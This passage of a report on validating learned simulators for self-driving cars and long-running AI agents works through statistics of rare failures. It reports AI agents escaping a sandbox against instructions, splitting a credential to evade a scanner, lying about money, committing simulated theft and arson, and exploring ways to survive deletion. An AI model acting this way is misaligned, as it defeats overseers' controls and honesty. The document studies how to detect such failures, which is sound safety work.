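| Validate the parts, the whole, or both | Test the vehicle, sensor and environment models separately | If one network generates everything, only the whole can be tested |
| Measure the variance of random models and make runs repeatable | Fix the random seed and repeat the run | The same method works, but the variance may be smaller than in reality |

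Waymo's layout control may help with the third requirement. If a separate program decides how other road users move and the world model only generates the sensor data, engineers can validate each one on its own. Waymo doesn't explain how it divides this work.

The EU regulation treats verification (including checks of the code and calculations) as assurance that a simulator won't behave unrealistically even for inputs that nobody can test. This is a reasonable hope for a physics engine whose equations still hold for those inputs, but a generative model could pass every numerical check and still delete a cyclist from the scene while a van hides her. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to show that the toolchain will perform the same way outside them, which a learned simulator's accuracy on familiar scenes doesn't guarantee.

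A more serious gap is that the credibility requirements don't explicitly cover how long a generated scene stays accurate, or for which driving policies. Suppose a company validates its simulator with driving software that keeps well away from cyclists, then releases a version that passes closer to them. The simulator hasn't changed, so the requirements for managing new simulator releases don't apply. But the test now depends on close passes, which the validation hardly covered. As with Mittal and Gupta's robot arm, error margins measured on the old behaviour may be far too narrow for the new behaviour.

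A manufacturer could close this gap without new legislation. The envelope could include a maximum run length and a limit on how far the car's behaviour may depart from the driving used for validation. The manufacturer could also repeat the validation whenever the driving software changes substantially. An authority could ask for these limits when it reviews the envelope.

Technical standards don't yet provide a ready-made method. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for assessing simulations, including the EU's and one from NASA. It describes the EU requirements as general and qualitative, and concludes that all five frameworks suit standalone models better than systems made of several models. In October, the standards body ISO (2026) published a scheme for qualifying whole virtual test environments, in both open and closed loop, but it doesn't cover the validation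 of individual simulation models. A world model that generates the road, the traffic and the sensor data is both a single model and most of the test environment, so it doesn't fit neatly into either approach.

### Hazards that nobody has recorded

Developers argue that they can safely test some hazards only in simulation. A test track can supply a dummy pedestrian or a fallen bicycle, but not a tornado or a flooded suburb. TTNews quotes a Waymo spokeswoman as saying that traditional simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect" and that the new model can explore situations the fleet has never directly observed. Without such a tool, the software might first encounter one of these hazards on a public road with passengers in the car.

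A developer has no fleet data with which to check a simulation of a situation its fleet has never observed. Videos from other sources can show roughly what a tornado looks like, but not what Waymo's lidar would register or how nearby drivers would respond to a Waymo car. A generated tornado can still expose a fault in the software, but a pass shows only that the software can handle the tornadoes this simulator generates.

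The developer can test how well the simulator handles unfamiliar hazards in general. Suppose the fleet has recorded 50 vehicles driving the wrong way. The developer could leave all 50 recordings out of the driving-specific training, generate similar encounters, and compare the simulated sensor data and drivers' reactions with the recorded ones. Good agreement would be some evidence that the simulator can be trusted on hazards the fleet hasn't met, though weaker evidence for hazards very unlike wrong-way driving. Genie 3's original training might also have included videos of wrong-way drivers, so the hazard might not be entirely new to the model.

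After a car goes on sale, road data can provide the missing comparison. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report every year on whether the car's real performance is consistent with its pre-release safety assessment. A fleet could record enough cut-ins within weeks, but a fleet driving ten million miles a year would encounter a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles only once every ten years, on average.

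## Can a simulator be validated at the horizons where unsafe behaviour appears?

Most of the checks described so far lasted seconds, but developers now let software agents work unattended for hours or days, and some of the misbehaviour they have recorded came late in a run. A tester can validate a simulator over such spans with a few hundred long real runs if the failures are fairly common. Rare failures soon require an impractical number of runs, and each method of reducing that number supports a narrower claim about the simulator.

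### How far into a run agents misbehave

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then published its results.

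In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it because its code contained a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI notes that each action in a sequence like this can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, which is one reason a short test can be misleading.

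OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. The account gives no total number of runs, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI, a company that builds autonomous agents for businesses, ran much longer simulations. In *Emergence World*, they put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them vote, publish and trade credits, but also punch, steal and burn buildings. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

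Emergence World runs on rules written by programmers rather than a learned model, and a database stores its state, so changes such as thefts of credits persist. The experiment shows when agents' behaviour changed in one invented town, and the company that built the town ran the study. The prompts also encouraged some of the crime. Each agent had to maintain an "influence" score, and its instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, though they also said that physical violence is criminal. The prompt for one role recommended physical confrontations. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would break rules in ordinary use.

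Published crime counts also differ. Fortune (2026) reports 183 crimes for the town run by Grok, and Verdict reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts for the town run by Gemini. The totals in the table's first column come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Crimes in the company's post | Crimes stated in the paper | Actions flagged by a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | | 1,018 |
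| Mixed | 352 | 237 | 600 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

Akkil and colleagues count only successful punches, thefts and arsons as crimes. Verdict's two figures add up to 618, so the other 65 of Gemini's 683 crimes may be thefts. The classifier's figures are higher because they also include deception, failed attempts and actions that merely mention a crime. The two totals for the mixed town remain unexplained. The paper's breakdown for that town also includes a threat, which doesn't fit its definition of a crime, and lists 28 arsons for one agent, while another passage lists 56. All the results come from one representative run per town, and the numbers varied between runs.

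The timing of the flagged actions matters more here than their number. In the Claude town, the classifier flagged no actions in the first nine days and 29 from the tenth day on. An audit confirmed that 18 were lies about money, in which agents claimed to have no credits when asking for some. The other 11 were part of experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them. The classifier failed to process up to 200 of the town's actions, so the first lie could have come earlier.

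In the mixed town, a Claude agent called Kade first broke the rules on day 10, after an agent running on Gemini had twice burned down Kade's home and the library. Kade responded with a threat and two thefts, its only violations in 4,122 actions. In the Claude-only town, it had committed none in 1,826 actions. Both Kade and the Claude town would have passed a nine-day test. In the Grok town, agents threw the first punches within hours.

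Akkil and colleagues note that the towns had clearly diverged within a week, and suggest that early records might predict later outcomes. Five towns with one reported run each are too few to test this, and the Claude town's first week had no flagged deception that could have predicted the later lies.

Two other studies lasted about as long. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports on the company's 16-day sequel, which added staged shocks such as phishing attacks. When agents believed that humans might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tested agents that had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. The agents' failures included destructive actions on the systems they were using. But some of the researchers were trying to provoke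 failures, so a single failure may have developed in much less than two weeks.

### Seconds against days

The first four rows below are checks of learned simulators from earlier sections, and the last two are the cases of misbehaviour with the clearest timing.

| Case | Time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal simulator compared with recordings | 7.4 seconds | 368 |
| Veo simulator used to rank robot policies | 8 seconds | |
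| Simulated road users in Waymo's challenge | 8 seconds | |
| InertialWorld used to rank robot policies | | Up to 113 |
| OpenAI's model finds a way out of its sandbox | 1 hour | |
| Kade's first violation | Day 10 | 4,122 in all 15 days |

For a software agent, steps matter more than hours. Kade took about 275 actions a day, so its whole run had about 36 times as many steps as the longest InertialWorld test. A robot that receives 50 commands a second would need 180,000 steps to cover the hour that OpenAI's model spent on the sandbox.

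Some learned simulators have passed much longer checks. ACE2S reproduced the average climate over ten years, and the glacier simulators forecast 15 years of ice flow. But decades of weather records or physics simulations were available for comparison, and no agent was reacting to the simulator's output.

### The runs that the simulator was meant to replace

To check a simulator's predictions at horizon $H$, a tester needs real runs of length $H$ in which the policy under test chooses the actions, and these are the runs the simulator was meant to replace. Doing them would still be worthwhile if one validation covered many later policies. But in Mittal and Gupta's robot-arm experiment, a change in how the arm moved invalidated error margins for even a single step, and over thousands of steps a new policy has many more chances to reach unfamiliar situations.

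The number of runs depends on how rare the failure is. If a failure has probability $p$ in each run, then $n$ independent runs all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a failure happens in fewer than one run in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 15 days each, that is 45,000 agent-days, or 123 years. A thousand copies of the agent running in parallel could finish in 45 days, so time is a smaller obstacle than the cost of computing and the risk of giving so many untested agents access to real accounts. In Emergence World, agents influence one another, so a whole town counts as one run and the total rises to 450,000 agent-days.

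OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to its model. If the model completed 300 independent runs in that time, the true rate per run could still be as high as 1%.

Confirming a simulated failure rate takes even more real runs than setting an upper bound. Suppose the simulator predicts one failure in 1,000 runs, and the tester wants to know the real rate to within about 50%. Random variation in a count of 16 failures is about eight either way, so she needs roughly 16 real failures, which would take about 16,000 runs at the predicted rate.

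Running 45,000 agents for one day each would be equivalent to running 3,000 agents for 15 days if the failure were equally likely on every day. But the first flagged lies in the Claude town appeared on the tenth day, which one-day runs would never reach.

### How accurate would each step have to be?

A tester might instead try to make the simulator accurate enough at each step that long runs don't need checking. Suppose that, in every situation, the simulated probability of any event at the next step differs from the real one by at most $\varepsilon$. If the simulator and the real environment run side by side from the same situation, with their random numbers matched so that they agree as often as possible, they give the same next observation with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

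As long as they agree, the policy sees the same history in both and takes the same action. The probability that they disagree at any point in $h$ steps is therefore at most $h\varepsilon$. If they never disagree, a harmful event $E$ happens in both runs or in neither, provided that the observations and actions reveal whether it happened. It follows that

$$\big|Q_\pi(E)-P_\pi(E)\big|\le h\,\varepsilon .$$

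To measure a rate of one in 1,000 to within a tenth of its value, the tester can tolerate a bias of at most 0.0001. Over 10,000 steps, the bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most one in 100 million. For a software tool with one correct reply to each call, showing this would take about 300 million checked replies without a mistake, by the $3/n$ rule. These checks would establish only the average error rate over the calls tested, but the bound holds only if the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation.

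This worst case may be far too pessimistic. In the TextWorld puzzles, nearly 30% of the simulator's predictions failed an exact-match test. With that figure as $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes useless after four steps, yet agents succeeded almost exactly as often in the simulator as in the real environment. Many discrepancies are harmless, but the bound counts each one as if it could change the verdict. If only one discrepancy in 1,000 mattered, $\varepsilon$ could be 1,000 times larger for the same bound. Mistakes that create false failures can also cancel out mistakes that hide real ones. Some systems also recover from a discrepancy, as a walking robot does when it returns to its normal stride.

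Measuring error as a proportion gives a less demanding bound. If the simulated probability of every possible next observation is within a proportion $\delta$ of the real one, the probability of $E$ is wrong by a factor of at most about $(1+\delta)^h$. If $\delta$ is 0.00001 and there are 10,000 steps, the simulated rate is within about 10% of the real one, however rare the event is. But the simulator must also get the probabilities of rare observations right. If it never produces one of them, $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is useless.

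The original worst case is realistic when the simulator omits a hazard. Suppose an agent has a one in 100 million chance of escaping a real sandbox at each step, and no chance of escaping the simulated one. Over 10,000 steps, the real escape rate is almost exactly 0.0001 and the simulated rate is zero, so the bias is as large as the bound allows.

OpenAI's two incidents were of this kind, because both depended on a gap in the real environment's defences. A simulator trained on ordinary sessions might block every attempt to leave the sandbox, however long the model kept trying. The real scanner missed a credential split into two pieces, but a language model imitating the scanner might recognise and block it. With either mistake, the model would pass in simulation despite failing in the real environment, and the simulator's average accuracy would barely change.

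### Restarting from real states

Starting the simulator partway through real runs is one remedy for drift in simulated software, and it also shortens the period the simulator has to cover. Suppose a tester has 100 real runs of 15 days and saved the state at the start of each day. From each of the 1,500 saved states, she simulates the next day 100 times. She then has 150,000 simulated days, including 10,000 simulations of day ten, and the simulator has to be trustworthy for only one day at a time. She can estimate the chance of a failure during the whole run by adding up the chances that the first failure happens on each day.

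With restarts, the simulator has to be accurate only near real states. The worst-case bound stays the same, because the biases of 15 separate days still add up to $h\varepsilon$.

The saved state has to include everything that affects safety. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues note that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. If a tester restarted the mixed town on day 10 without Kade's memory of the fires, Kade would have no reason to retaliate. Emergence World stores its agents' memories in a database, so they are easy to save, but a tester can't restore the memory of a person who has been exchanging emails with a real agent.

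OpenAI tested its new safeguards by recreating a small set of real situations in which the model had misbehaved and running them again with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The model did not always repeat its earlier actions, partly because OpenAI could not recreate the environments perfectly. The test provides evidence about known kinds of failure, but it doesn't provide a failure rate because OpenAI chose situations that had already gone wrong.

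Restarts can generally support claims about how a policy will behave over a short span from the kinds of state it has actually reached. A state that occurs in fewer than 3% of runs could be missing from all 100 recordings, along with any failure that begins there.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Even in a perfect simulator, a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs takes a lot of computation to measure. *Splitting* reduces this computation by dividing the route to failure into stages that are each fairly common. For example, an agent that escapes from a sandbox might first meet a restriction, then look for a way around it, find one, and use it. If each of these four stages follows the one before with probability 0.1, the escape has probability $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000.

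The tester starts 1,000 simulated runs and saves the state of the hundred or so that reach the first stage. She starts 1,000 new runs from those states, with different random numbers, and saves the ones that reach the second stage. After doing this for all four stages, she multiplies the four proportions to estimate the probability that a run reaches the fourth stage. If the restarted runs were independent, the estimate from these 4,000 partial runs would have a standard error of about 19% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 complete runs for the same precision.

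Splitting reduces sampling noise but does not correct the simulator's bias. If the simulated probability of each of four stages is 20% too low, the final rate is 59% too low. However, stages that occur often are much easier to check against reality than the failure is. In 300 real runs, about 30 should reach the first stage, and the tester can save the real state in each of those runs and use it to check the second stage.

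A tester may not need a learned simulator for an agent that works in software. If the agent works inside a virtual machine, a computer that runs as a program on another computer, she can copy the whole machine at each stage and continue from the copy in the real software. This doesn't work for a physical robot, which can't be copied partway through a movement. Even in software, restoring a copy doesn't reset the outside services the agent has contacted.

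The result is a rate for one specified kind of failure, and it is only as accurate as the simulator is between stages. The tester also has to know in advance which stages lead to the failure. She might guess the stages of a sandbox escape, but she is less likely to anticipate that the agent Kade would steal after another agent burned down the library.

### Steering the simulator towards failure

To find out whether a policy can fail, a tester can search for failures directly and doesn't need the simulator to produce events at realistic frequencies. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) does this with video simulators that turn a large set of random numbers, called noise, into a video. For a given starting image and sequence of actions, the noise determines what happens, so a tester can search the futures the simulator can produce by searching over noise.

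Each round of the search works like this:

1. The simulator generates a video from the current noise.
2. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, estimates whether the video shows a described event, such as "the coffee beans spill".
3. The method changes the noise to make the answer "yes" more likely than "no".
4. A second score keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, since unusual noise produces implausible videos.

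The driving simulator uses 921,600 random numbers. A vector of that many random numbers drawn from a normal distribution almost always has a length close to 960, the square root of 921,600, so the second score penalises other lengths. It also penalises patterns among the numbers.

Seo and colleagues tested steering on 100 recorded failures of a robot arm. Given the first images and the arm's actions, the simulator showed a failure in 94% of cases with steering and 54% without. Every test case was a real failure, so a simulator that always showed failures would have scored 100%. There is some evidence that steering doesn't just add failures indiscriminately. It produced few false alarms in a test with a toy car, where the true outcomes were known, and it made beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one.

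The search finds possible crashes, however unlikely they are. The toy car's steering command reverses at random one time in five, and Seo and colleagues counted a crash as possible if any sequence of reversals could cause it. A crash that needed ten particular reversals in a row would count, although it would happen about once in ten million attempts.

The method is also limited to failures that the simulator can produce. A version of the driving simulator that had not been trained on collisions could not produce them even with steering. The method would therefore miss a hazard absent from the training data, such as an unknown gap in a sandbox. Its predictions are short, at 25 frames for driving and five for the robot arm, and each takes several minutes to generate.

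A failure found by searching a simulator can support the claim that a policy can fail in a particular way, once someone has reproduced it in the real world. The Gemini Robotics Team did this for some of its simulated hazards. Seo and colleagues' main results concern failures that had already happened, but they also provide indirect evidence that the imagined failures matter. When they trained a robot policy to rely less on demonstrations that failed under steering, its success rate rose from 39% to 71%. But if a search finds nothing, the tester has learned little about the failure rate, because the failure may be missing from the simulator or the search may have missed it.

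### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A tester who does want a rate can combine a large number of cheap simulated runs with a small number of real ones. She makes $n$ real runs and, for each, a simulated run from the same starting point. She also makes a much larger number $N$ of simulated runs from other starting points. If $\bar Y_n$ is the harm rate in the real runs, and $\bar X_n$ and $\bar X_N$ are the rates in the paired and the larger set of simulated runs, the corrected estimate is

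$$\hat p=\bar Y_n+\beta\,(\bar X_N-\bar X_n).$$

Suppose 100 real runs and 100 simulated runs begin from the same starting points. Twelve runs in each set end in harm, and ten of the starting points lead to harm in both. In another 100,000 simulated runs, the rate of harm is 10%. The 100 shared starting points were apparently a little more dangerous than average, so the 12% rate in the real runs is probably too high. With $\beta$ at 0.8, the corrected estimate is $12+0.8\times(10-12)$, or 10.4%.

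The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between paired outcomes. With the best choice of $\beta$ and a very large $N$, $n$ real runs are as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ real runs without the simulator. The correlation in the example is about 0.8, so 100 real runs are as informative as about 278. That figure would be 133 with a correlation of 0.5 and about 1,000 with a correlation of 0.95.

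This method can support a claim about the real rate of a fairly common harm, even if the simulator is inaccurate. A poor simulator lowers the correlation, so the correction helps little, but the estimate is still right on average, apart from a small bias if the tester calculates $\beta$ from the same runs. The real runs must use the policy that the claim covers and be a fair sample of the situations it covers.

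A high correlation between simulated and real outcomes is difficult to achieve over long runs. Two real runs from the same starting point can end differently, as the repeated runs in Emergence World did, and a simulator can't predict that randomness. If the starting point explains only a quarter of the variation in outcomes, even a perfect simulator's outcomes have a correlation of 0.25 with real ones, and adding simulated runs to 100 real runs gives the precision of 107 real runs. Averaging many simulated runs from each starting point raises the 107 to 133. Real and simulated runs that start from the same state, saved late in a run, should correlate better because less can happen before the outcome.

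The correction helps least with a failure that nobody has seen. If all 100 real runs are harmless, their outcomes don't vary, so the tester can't estimate a correlation. Even if she could count them as 278 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall only from 3% to 1.1%. For 100 runs to be as informative as 3,000, the correlation would have to be 0.983. The simulator would then have to predict almost every individual failure, and the tester can't establish that it does from 100 harmless runs.
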